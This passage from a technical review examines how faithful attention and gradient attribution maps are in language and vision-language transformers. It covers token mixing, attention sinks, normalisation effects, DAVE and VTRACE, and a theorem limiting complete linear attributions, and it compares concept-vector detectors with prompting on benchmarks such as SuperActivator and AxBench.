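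In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of function tokens such as "of", "the" and commas. This raised the attention on those tokens by 16–24%, but it had no effect on GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, may have harmed LLaMA-3.2-3B, and had mixed effects on OPT-1.3B that roughly cancelled out. They conclude that attention averaged over heads and layers describes a model but doesn't show what limits it. The evidence is limited, since they ran the LLaMA tests with only two random seeds. They also verified the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while the null results are for distances of 40 to 90.

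For images, *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan et al., 2026) reports a correlation of 0.001 between how concentrated a model's attention was and whether its answer was correct. Yet masking the top 30% of patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points. In the same three model families, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports that a classifier using 11 attention features predicted correctness with only 52–55% accuracy. A more elaborate probe in a separate setting reached a better AUROC of 0.725 (0.5 is chance). These results show that sharp attention is a poor sign of a correct answer. They are weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a map can accurately show the evidence behind a wrong answer.

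Attention can pass a removal test. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a vision-language model with a "visual grounder", a component that selects image regions. Masking the regions that the grounder attended to cut accuracy on a visual search benchmark from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%. Averaged attention also came second to LTP in Jantsch and colleagues' tests on SQuAD. Attention maps are therefore worth testing as explanations, but a map isn't an explanation just because it shows attention weights.

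### Token mixing

Attention mixes information between tokens, so even a perfect measure of how much the model uses a position would not show how much it uses the word or patch that entered there. As a rough illustration, if every layer replaced 10% of an embedding with information from other positions, only about 8% of the original would remain after 24 layers (0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08). Real layers are not this uniform, and they can add information without erasing what was there.

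Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, so that each position held information only about its own word. The average τ between attention and gradients was then 0.48 to 0.84, and the correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores rose by about 0.375 on average. The obvious explanation is the mixing of information between positions in the BiLSTM, though the two encoders also differ in other ways. In the BiLSTM, the embedding at "was" can carry information about "waste", so moving attention from one word to the other may change the prediction very little.

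Gino Brunner and colleagues reported in 2020 that BERT's embeddings strongly mix information from different input tokens, although one can still largely identify which token each embedding started from.

In text, punctuation may play a similar role. Dangal and Shakya inserted commas at places that resembled clause boundaries and found that this improved the model's predictions 40 to 80 tokens later. They suggest that function tokens matter because of the context that builds up in their embeddings. If so, a heatmap that highlights a comma may reflect the content of the clause before it. However, they inserted the content words in their control at random positions, so part of the benefit may come from the placement of the commas.

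The effect also varies by model. Replacing prepositions with a newline character damaged OPT-1.3B's performance more than replacing content words did at 16 of the 21 distances tested, but this was not true of LLaMA-3.2-1B at any distance. The estimated damage varied by up to a factor of two between repeats of the experiment, so only the large difference between models seems dependable.

Mixing affects any map built from late-layer scores, including the raw concept scores in the SuperActivator study. A simple check is to blank a patch in the input and recompute the score at its position. If the "boat" score at a water patch stays high after that patch is blanked, the evidence came from somewhere else.

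One fix is to trace information back to the input, as attention rollout does. Attention flow, a related method, treats the layers as a network of pipes and computes how much can flow from one token to another. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes attention flow as agreeing better with gradient and ablation scores than raw attention does. But tracing attention weights alone does not work reliably in current language models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rollout did worse than a plain average of attention on all three of Jantsch and colleagues' datasets. Rollout assumes a fixed split between the information a token keeps and the information it receives through attention, and it ignores the content that attention moves, which methods such as LTP do follow.

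Another option is to read the concept at an earlier layer, where less mixing has taken place. However, concept scores separate less clearly in early layers, so a layer that is good for detecting "boat" may be poor for locating it.

### Attention sinks and bright background patches

Some positions get high values in heatmaps regardless of what the input contains. A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no token has information useful to that head. In language models, much of this attention goes to an attention sink, usually the first token.

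Dangal and Shakya found an example of an attention sink by accident while measuring how attention falls with distance. LLaMA-3.2-1B gave tokens 95 positions back about 13% as much attention as tokens five positions back, but at a distance of exactly 100, the figure was 367%. In their sampling scheme, that distance sometimes landed on the first token, which received enough attention to dominate the average, so they excluded the measurement. In a heatmap, the same effect would make the first word of every text look important.

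Image transformers have a similar problem with patches. In 2023 Timothée Darcet and colleagues found that large image transformers turn a small share of patches, often in plain background, into tokens whose embeddings have unusually large norms. These tokens held less information about their own position and pixels than ordinary patches did, but more about the whole image, so the models seemed to be using uninformative patches to store global information. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) notes that such outliers dominate the attention maps of several modern models and hide meaningful parts of the image. It recommends using attention maps only as qualitative visualisations.

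Long embeddings can also distort concept scores. The score z · v doubles if z doubles in length, so a patch of empty sky could get a high "boat" score just because its embedding is long. Normalising the embeddings first, as Goldberg and colleagues do, removes this effect but not any information about the boat that the model has stored in the sky patch.

Darcet and colleagues fixed this by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, that do not correspond to any part of the image. Models trained with registers used them for storage, and the bright background patches largely disappeared. Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so in 2025 Nick Jiang and colleagues proposed a method that works on existing models. They identified a small set of neurons that produce the long embeddings, and moved those neurons' activations to an extra, untrained token when running the model. They reported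 cleaner maps and results close to those of trained registers.

These repairs improve a map's appearance and often its localisation accuracy, but it is less certain that they make it more faithful. If information about the whole image passes through a register, a heatmap drawn over the patches alone leaves out part of the computation. If a model without registers stores that information in sky patches, a bright sky patch in a late-layer map correctly shows which token the model used, but not whether the pixels of the sky mattered. Determining that requires tracing the stored information back to the patches it came from.

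Another option is to change the attribution method rather than the model. LeGrad (2025) sums the gradients of attention maps across layers, and Wróbel and colleagues credit it with filtering out register-like artefacts. Its results in the comparison with DAVE below show that a map without these artefacts can still fail to identify the right object.

### Gradients through normalisation and softmax

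Gradient methods run into a different problem, because transformers repeatedly rescale their embeddings. Take the embedding (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Dividing it by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that the target is the first entry, 0.6. Its gradients with respect to the original two entries are 0.128 and −0.096, so input × gradient gives

3 × 0.128 = 0.384 and 4 × (−0.096) = −0.384

The attributions add up to 0 instead of 0.6 because doubling the embedding leaves its normalised version unchanged, so the effects of increasing all its entries in proportion have to cancel. This violates conservation, the property that the attribution going into a layer adds up to the attribution coming out. Conservation is similar to completeness, but applies to each layer.

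Softmax, the step that converts attention scores into weights, has a similar effect. With scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Input × gradient for the larger weight gives 2 × 0.105 = 0.21, well short of 0.88. With scores of 10 and 0, the larger weight is almost exactly 1, but the attribution falls to about 0.0005 because softmax is saturated and its gradient is close to zero.

AttnLRP, the version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, replaces the gradient with special rules for these operations:

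- For normalisation, it treats the scaling factor as a constant. In the example, the first entry then gets the full 0.6.
- For the product of an attention weight and a token's content, it gives half of the relevance to each.
- For softmax, it uses a first-order approximation. With scores of 2 and 0, the scores still receive only 0.21, and the other 0.67 goes to a constant term that belongs to no token.

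The normalisation rule restores conservation, but the softmax rule does not. Jantsch and colleagues use the same softmax approximation in LTP and measured how much attribution is lost on 200 factual prompts. The loss was about 2.3% per layer, which they describe as a small proportion, but it adds up to roughly 74% over the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, their main test model. This is consistent with the gap they measured between the total attribution and the logit, which was 0.73 for LTP. The gap was 1.01 for input × gradient, about what it would be if the attributions summed to zero, and 6.59 for the plain gradient.

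Conservation seems less important than it looks from these numbers. LTP loses most of the logit on the way to the input, yet it did best in the deletion-style tests on the same kind of prompts. A loss that affects all tokens about equally does not change their ranking. The loss does matter when someone interprets the size of a score, as in the claim that a word contributed a third of the logit.

LTP also avoids the model's final softmax by explaining the logit instead of the probability. Jantsch and colleagues point out that the gradient of the probability vanishes when the model is very confident. However, LTP misses any component that raises a word's probability only by lowering the logits of other words, because the word's own logit doesn't change.

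### Patch-grid artefacts

In image transformers, gradient maps often show a regular grid that follows the edges of the patches. DAVE, which Wróbel and colleagues introduced in February 2026, tries to remove it. The method treats each layer as a matrix L(X) that depends on the input X and then multiplies it, plus a constant. The derivative of such a layer has two parts:

derivative = L(X) + (change in L(X)) × X

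The second part of the derivative can be much larger than the first. For example, a layer might multiply a number x by a gate, 0.5 + 0.01 sin(1000x). The gate stays between 0.49 and 0.51, so the layer roughly halves its input. But near x = 1, the second part ranges from about −10 to 10, depending on where x falls on the sine wave. DAVE drops this part and keeps the gate.

The method then shifts, rotates and flips the image, adds noise, and computes a map for each version. It moves the maps back to the original position, averages them, and multiplies the average by the image. A boat moves with the image, so it lines up again when the maps are moved back. Because the patch grid stays fixed while the image moves, its lines land in different places in the realigned maps, and averaging blurs them out. Wróbel and colleagues use 50 versions per image, each with its own forward and backward pass.

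The two localisation scores are GridPG and EnergyPG. GridPG combines four photographs of different classes into one image and measures the share of positive attribution that falls in the photograph of the target class. A uniform map would score 25%. EnergyPG measures the share of positive attribution that falls inside a box around the object in an ordinary photograph. ViT-B and DeiT-III-B are supervised image transformers, while DINO-B was trained without labels and has a classifier added on top.

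| Method | GridPG: ViT-B | GridPG: DeiT-III-B | GridPG: DINO-B | EnergyPG: ViT-B | EnergyPG: DeiT-III-B | EnergyPG: DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 32.7 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 55.3 | 67.3 | 70.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 39.9 | 31.7 | 37.0 | 58.5 | 68.1 | 72.2 |
| LeGrad | 47.7 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 82.3 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 53.8 | 37.5 | 60.8 | 77.7 | 76.0 |
| Chefer-LRP | 55.0 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 80.8 | 81.9 | 81.6 |
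| DAVE | 60.2 | 65.8 | 51.3 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 83.4 |

DAVE has the best GridPG on all three models, although its lead is small on ViT-B and DINO-B. On ViT-B, Chefer-LRP, an earlier method that weights attention by gradients, beats DAVE on EnergyPG. LeGrad is second on EnergyPG for DINO-B, but its GridPG there is barely above the 25% that a uniform map would score. LeGrad seems to find objects without distinguishing the target class from the others. EnergyPG cannot measure this, because most of the ordinary photographs in the test have one main object.

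The faithfulness evidence is weaker. It comes from the deletion curves discussed earlier, which can miss a redundant part of the object. DAVE's curves are among the flattest on two other models.

DAVE's cleaner maps may also describe the model's computation less completely. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the grid patterns contribute to the model's behaviour, but remove them because they reveal little about individual predictions. DAVE also drops the change in L(X), which treats the attention weights as fixed, so the map shows what the model moved between patches but not why it attended to them. In Jantsch and colleagues' tests on factual prompts, LTP ranked input tokens best when the content paths had 50–70% of the weight and the paths that control attention and gating had the rest, which suggests that the control paths matter too, at least in language models. DAVE recovers a little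 of the control paths' contribution by averaging over altered images, but only the part that stays consistent as the image moves.

### Generated reasoning between input and answer

Many current vision-language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the image affects the answer largely through that text. An attribution method that measures direct effects on the answer will assign most of the attribution to the reasoning text and little to the image patches that produced it.

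*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of an officer wearing a cap. Direct attribution ranked the cap only 164th out of 176 image patches. Following the single strongest path through the generated reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to 2nd.

Summing over paths matters because the input with the strongest single path may not have the largest total effect. Suppose the cap influences four reasoning words by 0.2 each, and each word influences the answer by 0.3. Each path contributes 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, for a total of 0.24. A background patch influences only one of these words, by 0.5, so that path contributes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which is more than any single path from the cap but less than the cap's total.

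Their method, VTRACE, stores the direct influence of every token on every later token in a matrix W. Multiplying W by itself gives the influence along two-step paths, and so on, so the total is

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

where γ sets how much longer paths count. The series ends because tokens can influence only later ones.

Yuan and colleagues also found that existing methods rank words too highly compared with image patches. For instance, the option letters in a multiple-choice question often outranked the part of the picture that answered it. To correct this, VTRACE masks the whole image, the whole prompt, and then both, and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. It uses Shapley values to divide the fall between the image and the text. If the falls are 2, 5 and 6 respectively, the image gets ½(2 + 6 − 5) = 1.5 and the text gets 4.5. VTRACE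 would then rescale the image scores to make up a quarter of the total.

The table gives insertion and deletion scores for the model Qwen3-VL-8B on MMStar, a benchmark of questions that depend on an image. In the "image" columns, only image patches are ranked and removed, while the "joint" columns also include words from the prompt.

| Method | What it uses | Image insertion | Image deletion | Joint insertion | Joint deletion |
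|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | All paths through the reasoning | 0.600 | 0.352 | 0.581 | 0.180 |
| AttnLRP | Relevance rules | 0.563 | 0.384 | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| FlashTrace | A few steps through the reasoning | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.554 | 0.204 |
| IFR | Routes through model components | 0.539 | 0.409 | 0.507 | 0.222 |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights | 0.539 | 0.439 | 0.501 | 0.273 |
| FlowTracer | Attention flow towards the answer | 0.532 | 0.412 | 0.506 | 0.226 |
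| ReAGent | Random replacement of tokens | 0.505 | 0.458 | 0.371 | 0.325 |
| HETA | Second derivatives and masking | 0.497 | 0.463 | 0.489 | 0.245 |

VTRACE leads on all four scores and on the five other benchmarks. HETA comes last in the image columns, although its developers found it more faithful than existing methods on language models, so an advantage on text does not guarantee one on images.

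Most of VTRACE's gain comes from adding up the paths. Removing this step lowers its joint insertion score across the benchmarks from 0.610 to 0.470, while removing the correction for the imbalance between image and text lowers it only to 0.602. The imbalance therefore seems to have a small effect on this measure, even if it makes individual heatmaps misleading.

Yuan and colleagues keep the original response fixed in their test, which limits what it can show about the model's reasoning. When they remove a patch, they measure how likely the model still is to produce each word of that response, given the original words before it. If they remove the cap, the word "cap" may become less likely, and the test counts that drop. But the model still predicts the later words from a text that mentions the cap, so the test doesn't capture how the model would have reasoned without seeing the cap. Letting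 the model write a new response after each removal would measure this, but it would take far more compute and produce texts that are hard to compare.

VTRACE's correction between image and text is also based on how much masking lowers the likelihood of the response, which is very close to what the test measures. This gives VTRACE some advantage in the joint columns, but not in the image columns, because the correction doesn't change the order of the patches.

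Even a faithful attribution map does not show that the generated text is true. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports cases where a multimodal model attends to the correct region of an image but describes it wrongly. An attribution can trace the words "a red cap" to the patches that show the cap even if the cap is blue.

### A limit on complete and linear attributions

The problems described so far have specific causes, and better methods can reduce them. The limit mentioned earlier, which Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024, applies to complete and linear methods, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, whether or not the model is a transformer.

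Suppose that a "boat" score depends on the brightness h of a hull patch, which is 0.8 in our photograph. The baseline is black, with h = 0. Consider two models:

- Model A computes f = h.
- Model B computes f = 2h up to h = 0.6, and then falls by 2 for every unit of extra brightness.

Both models give 0 at the baseline. At h = 0.8, model A gives 0.8 and model B gives 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. Since the attribution has to equal the change in score from the baseline, the patch gets 0.8 in both cases. But making the hull slightly brighter raises model A's score and lowers model B's, and nobody could tell from the attribution which would happen.

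With only one patch, completeness alone causes this problem, and linearity extends it to more patches. If we add the same function of the other patches to both models, integrated gradients and Shapley values still assign 0.8 to the hull patch.

The theorem generalises this under three main assumptions. The method must be complete and linear, the possible models must be flexible enough to bend between the baseline and the input (as neural networks can), and the user must be trying to infer the model's behaviour near the input from the attribution alone. For any rule the user follows, some models in the class make it no better than guessing. More exactly, the rule's rate of correctly detecting an effect and its rate of correctly reporting no effect add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

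This result covers the worst case. Integrated gradients may still do better than guessing on a typical trained transformer, whose nonlinearities may be less awkward than model B's. But we can't assume this without evidence about the particular model.

Several uses of attribution survive:

- **Accounting for a difference from a baseline.** An attribution of 0.8 correctly states how much of the change in score the method assigns to the patch. This is useful if the baseline is a comparison that someone cares about.
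- **Explaining restricted models.** If we know that a model is linear, dividing the attribution by the change in h gives the slope exactly. Model B is then impossible.
- **Finding candidates to test.** An attribution map can suggest which of 256 patches to examine first. The evidence comes from changing those patches and running the model again, so the theorem does not apply to it.
- **Answering the question that a method directly measures.** The plain gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in brightness, and leave-one-out gives the effect of blanking one patch. Neither method is complete in general, so both fall outside the theorem.

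The simplest way to answer a specific question about one patch is often to change the patch and see how the output changes, which takes one extra run of the model. Attribution is more useful when there are too many possible changes to try, but its assumptions also matter most in those cases.

### Disagreement between methods

If two methods give different maps for the same prediction, at least one must be a poor answer to the user's question. Krishna and colleagues found large disagreement between methods. In Jain and Wallace's tests, gradients agreed with leave-one-out scores more than attention did, by over 0.2 on average.

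Evaluations can also rank the same methods differently. On MMStar, IFR beat rollout on three of the four scores and tied with it on the fourth, image insertion. In Jantsch and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rollout beat IFR on all three datasets, and IFR did worse than a random order on two of them. The two evaluations used different models, inputs and targets, so both rankings may be correct, but neither can be assumed to hold for a new model.

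Some attribution methods disagree because they measure different things. Jain and Wallace computed gradients with the attention weights held fixed, while leave-one-out removes a word and recomputes those weights. A word that mainly redirects attention could therefore score high on leave-one-out and low on their gradient measure.

Attribution methods can agree with each other without being faithful. In the image of the dog, leave-one-out and the plain gradient agree perfectly, but both miss the redundant evidence.

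## Detection compared: token scores, pooled vectors and prompts

Whether a concept is present in a whole image or text can be decided from the concept scores of its tokens or by prompting the model. Goldberg and colleagues tested both kinds of detector on the same inputs, and those built on concept vectors usually performed better. However, the concept-vector detectors also learned from labelled data, which the prompt did not use.

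### From token scores to a verdict

Suppose an input has n tokens with concept scores s₁ to sₙ. The study tests five ways of turning them into one score S:

- Maximum: S = max(s₁, …, sₙ)
- Average: S = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ
- Last token: S = sₙ
- Summary token: S = z* · v*, where z* is the embedding of a token that stands for the whole input, and v* is a concept vector trained on such embeddings
- Random token: S = sⱼ for a token j picked at random, as a control

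The detector marks the concept as present if S is at least τ. For each concept and each rule, Goldberg and colleagues choose the layer and the threshold τ that give the best F1 on labelled validation data.

The average score can miss small objects. If a distant boat covers four of 256 patches, with scores of 6 there and 0 elsewhere, the average is 24/256 ≈ 0.09. A photograph of an empty lake in which every patch scores 0.2 would have a higher average. The maximum ranks these two photographs correctly, 6 against 0.2, but a single misleading patch can cause a false detection. A few high "person" scores could do this in the photograph of the dog in the car mirror.

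The maximum also depends on the number of tokens, because each one is another chance of a false alarm. If background patches were independent, keeping false alarms to 5% of boat-free photographs would require each patch to exceed the threshold only about 0.02% of the time. Essays that contain a rebuttal are probably longer than average, so the maximum may detect rebuttals slightly better on PERSUADE because of length alone.

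For text, the models in the study have no summary token, so Goldberg and colleagues average the token embeddings and train a separate concept vector on the averages. This is closer to the average rule than it sounds. The dot product is linear, so the average of the scores equals the score of the average embedding:

(1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ · v) = [(1/n) Σᵢ zᵢ] · v

Apart from normalisation, the two rules differ only in whether the vector was trained on single tokens or on averages. With Llama, training on averages raised F1 from 0.51 to 0.55 on PERSUADE, from 0.52 to 0.58 on El Capitan and from 0.28 to 0.35 on GoEmotions. The plain average is therefore weak on text partly because it uses a vector trained on single tokens.

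### The detection scores

The table gives F1 scores for linear separators on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. The "best pooled score" is the highest of the average, last-token and summary-token results on the test set. This slightly favours pooling because the test results determine which method is used. The prompt, given to the same model, is "Is the concept of c present in the following?"

| Dataset | Maximum token | Best pooled score | Prompt | Random token |
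|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.83 | 0.67 (average) | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Pascal | 0.82 | 0.71 (average) | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.57 | 0.51 (average) | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| PERSUADE | 0.64 | 0.55 (summary) | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| El Capitan | 0.70 | 0.58 (summary) | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| GoEmotions | 0.45 | 0.35 (summary) | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| CLEVR | 1.00 | 0.97 (average or summary) | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| iSarcasm | 0.92 | 0.91 (last token) | 0.79 | 0.71 |

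On the first six datasets, the maximum beats both alternatives by more than the 95% confidence intervals. It leads the better alternative by between 0.05 (on OpenSurfaces) and 0.14 (on COCO). The result also holds for other models and other ways of building the vector. The maximum came first in 47 of 48 combinations of these datasets with different models and vector types.

CLEVR is too easy a test to separate the methods, since almost any method can find a red cube in a picture with one object. On iSarcasm, the last token nearly ties with the maximum in the table, which shows the maximum's best result. The maximum led in only one of the eight combinations of model and vector type, although the intervals overlapped in four of the other seven. The artefacts mentioned earlier may explain this, though Goldberg and colleagues say the cause is unclear. Another possible reason is that sarcasm depends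 on a whole remark.

The prompt detects concepts fairly well in photographs but poorly in text. On PERSUADE, it does worse than the score of a randomly chosen token, which is hard to attribute to the model being unable to recognise a counterclaim.

### How far into the tail to go

Goldberg and colleagues tested how concentrated the useful evidence is by keeping the maximum rule and varying the threshold. They set the threshold so that a fraction δ of the labelled in-concept tokens in the validation data scored above it. For the concept "boat", a δ of 10% means a token must score as high as the top tenth of labelled boat patches.

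The best δ was usually 5–10%, and detection got worse as δ rose further. The best δ changed only modestly with depth. At every layer, most concepts were easiest to detect at 30% or less, and almost none at 50% or more. In an earlier version of the paper, iSarcasm was an exception, peaking at around 40%.

Detection always depends on the single highest-scoring token, and raising δ in the sweep only lowers the threshold that token must exceed. DebugML describes the sweep as showing that adding more tokens from the concept region hurts performance, which isn't quite accurate.

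The maximum rule also partly explains why the best δ is low. If each of 40 boat patches independently had a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, at least one would do so in 98.5% of photographs (1 − 0.9⁴⁰). Lowering the threshold further could detect almost no more boats but would cause more false alarms. The position of the peak is therefore weak evidence that only the highest scores are informative.

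The maximum's lead over the average is better evidence. If boat patches had the same distribution of scores as background patches, but shifted up by one standard deviation, and all patches varied independently, the average would do better. With 40 boat patches out of 256, it would find 89% of the boats at a false-alarm rate of 11%, while the maximum would find only 39% at the same rate. On real photographs the maximum does better, so the signal is probably not spread evenly over the boat. But some of the maximum's lead may arise because real patches are not independent. For example, a lake that slightly raises the "boat" score everywhere harms the average more than the maximum.

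The study includes no rule between these two extremes. For example, averaging the top 10% of token scores in each input would test whether moderately high scores improve detection over using the highest score alone.

Goldberg and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold of δ = 10% for every concept instead of tuning it. The fixed threshold beat the best pooled score or prompt on seven of the eight datasets, though the confidence intervals overlapped on two of them, El Capitan and iSarcasm. On PERSUADE, it scored 0.52, compared with 0.55 for the summary score and 0.64 for the tuned threshold. On COCO, it scored 0.80, slightly below the tuned threshold's 0.83.

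This is useful evidence that the result does not come from careful tuning, but the fixed rule needs more detailed labels than tuning does. Tuning τ requires only a yes-or-no label for each validation image, while finding the top tenth of boat patches requires someone to have marked the boats.

### Sparse autoencoder features

With sparse autoencoder features, the maximum scores about the same as the average: 0.578 against 0.579 on COCO, 0.631 for both on El Capitan, and 0.389 against 0.386 on GoEmotions. Changing δ also makes little difference.

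The average might do so well here because a sparse feature is exactly zero on most tokens, so the background adds nothing and the average depends only on the few tokens where the feature is active. By contrast, an ordinary concept vector gives every background patch a small positive or negative score. I find this plausible, but it would only explain why averaging stops hurting, not why a looser threshold does no harm.

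The autoencoder features are weaker detectors overall. Linear separators on CLIP reached 0.79 on COCO, 0.82 on Pascal and 0.56 on OpenSurfaces with the maximum rule. The autoencoder features for the same model reached 0.58, 0.67 and 0.48. The autoencoder was available at only one depth, while the separators could use the best of six, so some of this gap may come from the choice of layer.

### Is the comparison with prompting fair?

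The maximum and pooled scores used the same labels and allowed the same choice of layer and threshold, so comparing them is reasonably fair. The prompt, however, was tested in only one wording, without labels, examples or tuning, on a 2024 model that is much weaker than current ones.

The missing threshold matters most. Like a heatmap that marks every patch, a detector that always says yes still gets some credit from F1. If a share p of the inputs contain the concept, it scores

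F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

If a quarter of essays contain a rebuttal, answering "Yes" for every essay gives an F1 of 0.40. A vector detector with a tuned threshold can fall back on roughly this score even when its vector is useless, because τ can be set very low. The prompt has no such fallback, so if Llama answers "Yes" too rarely, its F1 can drop well below 0.40.

This seems to be what happened on PERSUADE. A quarter of the essays are positive, so a detector with an F1 of 0.29 and precision no worse than chance must miss at least two-thirds of the positives. The model's probabilities may still have separated the essays better than its answers did. If it gave "Yes" a probability of 0.4 for essays with a rebuttal and 0.1 for the rest, a threshold of 0.25 would separate them perfectly. But Goldberg and colleagues take the single most likely reply, so every answer would be "No" and the F1 would be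 zero.

Earlier work by Liu and colleagues, described in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), gives this explanation some independent support. In that work, on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, most disagreements between probes (classifiers trained on a model's embeddings) and the model's own answers came from differences in confidence. Cases where both were confident but disagreed were relatively rare.

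The prompt is also at a disadvantage because it contains only the dataset's name for the concept, while the vector detectors learn from the labels how the dataset uses that name. In COCO, "outdoor" is a category of objects such as benches and traffic lights, so a model that answers "Yes" for a photograph of an empty beach is marked wrong, although the answer is correct in the ordinary sense of the word. Similarly, "el capitan" is one of the nine topics in the El Capitan reviews, although every review is about that operating system.

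The format of the reply could also lower prompting's score. Only the reply "Yes" counts as positive, but the question does not ask for a one-word answer, so the rule, taken literally, would count "Yes, in the second paragraph" as a no.

The prompting baseline can vary widely between models. On PERSUADE, the same question scores 0.49 with Qwen and 0.29 with Llama. Qwen's score also beats the maximum for one of the four vector types, the only exception among the 48 combinations. On GoEmotions, however, the two models score about the same, 0.26 for Qwen and 0.25 for Llama. The study lists the Qwen model as Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which is built to output embeddings rather than replies, so the answers may come from a related model.

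One possible objection to the vector detectors turns out to be less serious. They do not depend on anyone having marked the boats patch by patch. The k-means vectors need only whole-input labels, yet with Llama they still beat the prompt on all six main datasets:

| Dataset | K-means vector, maximum token | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Pascal | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.54 | 0.49 |
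| PERSUADE | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| El Capitan | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| GoEmotions | 0.39 | 0.25 |

For someone who already has a few hundred labelled inputs, these results are a good reason to use a concept vector with this model. They are weaker evidence that vectors are better than prompting in general. A fairer test would use the same labels to improve the prompting method, by choosing among several wordings, adding a definition and some examples, and setting a threshold on the probability of "Yes" for each concept. The comparison doesn't apply to someone with no labels, because none of the study's vector detectors could run without them.

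### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection on a much larger set of concepts, and the gap between vectors and prompting almost disappeared. It used descriptions of 500 concepts for each of four layers across two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o-mini wrote passages that included each concept, and the Gemma models' ordinary responses served as passages without it. The test set also had harder negatives, in which a related word appears in a different sense. For example, a negative for a concept about river banks might mention a bank that lends money.

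Each trained method had 144 labelled passages per concept. One of the best was also one of the simplest, the difference in means:

v = (average of positive embeddings) − (average of negative embeddings)

Subtracting the average of the negatives removes what the two groups share. In the earlier example, boat patches averaged (2, 3). With that average as the vector, a patch of open water at (2, 0) scored 4. If the negatives average (2, 0), the difference is (0, 3) and the water scores 0.

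For the prompting method, Wu and colleagues asked a separate language model to rate the presence of the concept as 0, 1 or 2. They report AUROC, the probability that a random positive passage scores higher than a random negative one. AUROC needs no threshold, so their comparison avoids the main unfairness in the SuperActivator comparison. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | AUROC |
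|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Prompt | 0.929 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labels | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 |
| Input × gradient | 0.246 |

The prompt is only 0.013 behind the best method, and on the later layer of the larger Gemma it comes first by 0.001. These results differ greatly from those on PERSUADE. One likely reason is that there is no threshold here. Another is that a separate model rated the text, so the comparison is between that model's rating and a vector inside Gemma, rather than between two ways of extracting information from Gemma.

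The benchmark may be so easy that it can't separate good methods. A classifier that only counts words, with no language model, scores 0.914, which Wu and colleagues attribute to statistical biases in generated text. A trained method can pick up these biases, but a model prompted only about the concept cannot, so the trained methods' small lead over prompting may not reflect better recognition of concepts. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives, which limits this problem a little.

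AxBench also does not settle whether to use the maximum or the mean, because its task description defines a passage's score as the maximum over its tokens, while its results section defines it as the mean.

The two autoencoder rows show how much the result depends on labels. When Wu and colleagues used the feature whose automatic description matched the concept, the AUROC was 0.695. When they picked the feature that best separated the 144 labelled passages, it rose to 0.917. Much of the failure seems to come from the descriptions, not the features. Goldberg and colleagues also use labels to choose features, and they too find that these features perform worse than linear separators. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines, but its claim is about steering (changing what a model writes), not detection.

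The two attribution methods at the bottom are worse than guessing. An AUROC of 0.246 means that a passage without the concept scores higher than one with it about three times out of four. This is odd for integrated gradients, because its attributions are complete and their average should therefore rank passages of similar length roughly as the classifier does. The low score probably has more to do with how the benchmark set up these methods than with attribution in general. Still, it shows that a summed or averaged heatmap may not work as a detector and needs checking first.

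Most of these tests have about as many positive inputs as negative ones, unlike real monitoring. A detector that finds 90% of positives and raises a false alarm on 5% of negatives has an F1 of 0.92 when half the inputs are positive. When only 1% are positive, most of its alarms are false and its F1 falls to 0.26. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives to bring the positives down to about 1%, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed. This suggests that the ranking holds when positives are rare, but users could still see many false alarms.

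### Asking the question and then reading the embeddings

Prompts and vectors can also work together. Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI gave a version of GPT-4o a passage and a question about it, then trained a linear probe on the model's embeddings instead of relying on its reply. They call this "prompted probing". The question is meant to make the model gather evidence about the concept, to which the probe can then apply a learned threshold.

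They compared this with ordinary probes, with autoencoder features and with simply asking, on three kinds of task:

- finding harassment or violence in 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand
- telling correct from incorrect answers to factual questions chosen because GPT-4o finds them hard
- telling positive from negative film reviews

Tillman and Mossing conclude that asking the model without examples is a reasonable baseline, but probes can do substantially better with enough training data. This agrees with the SuperActivator results, and here both approaches used the same, stronger model. They recommend prompted probing where the extra computation is practical, because it needs fewer labels and generalises well, for example from English to other languages. For cases where it isn't practical, they found that probes on autoencoder features beat probes on raw embeddings.

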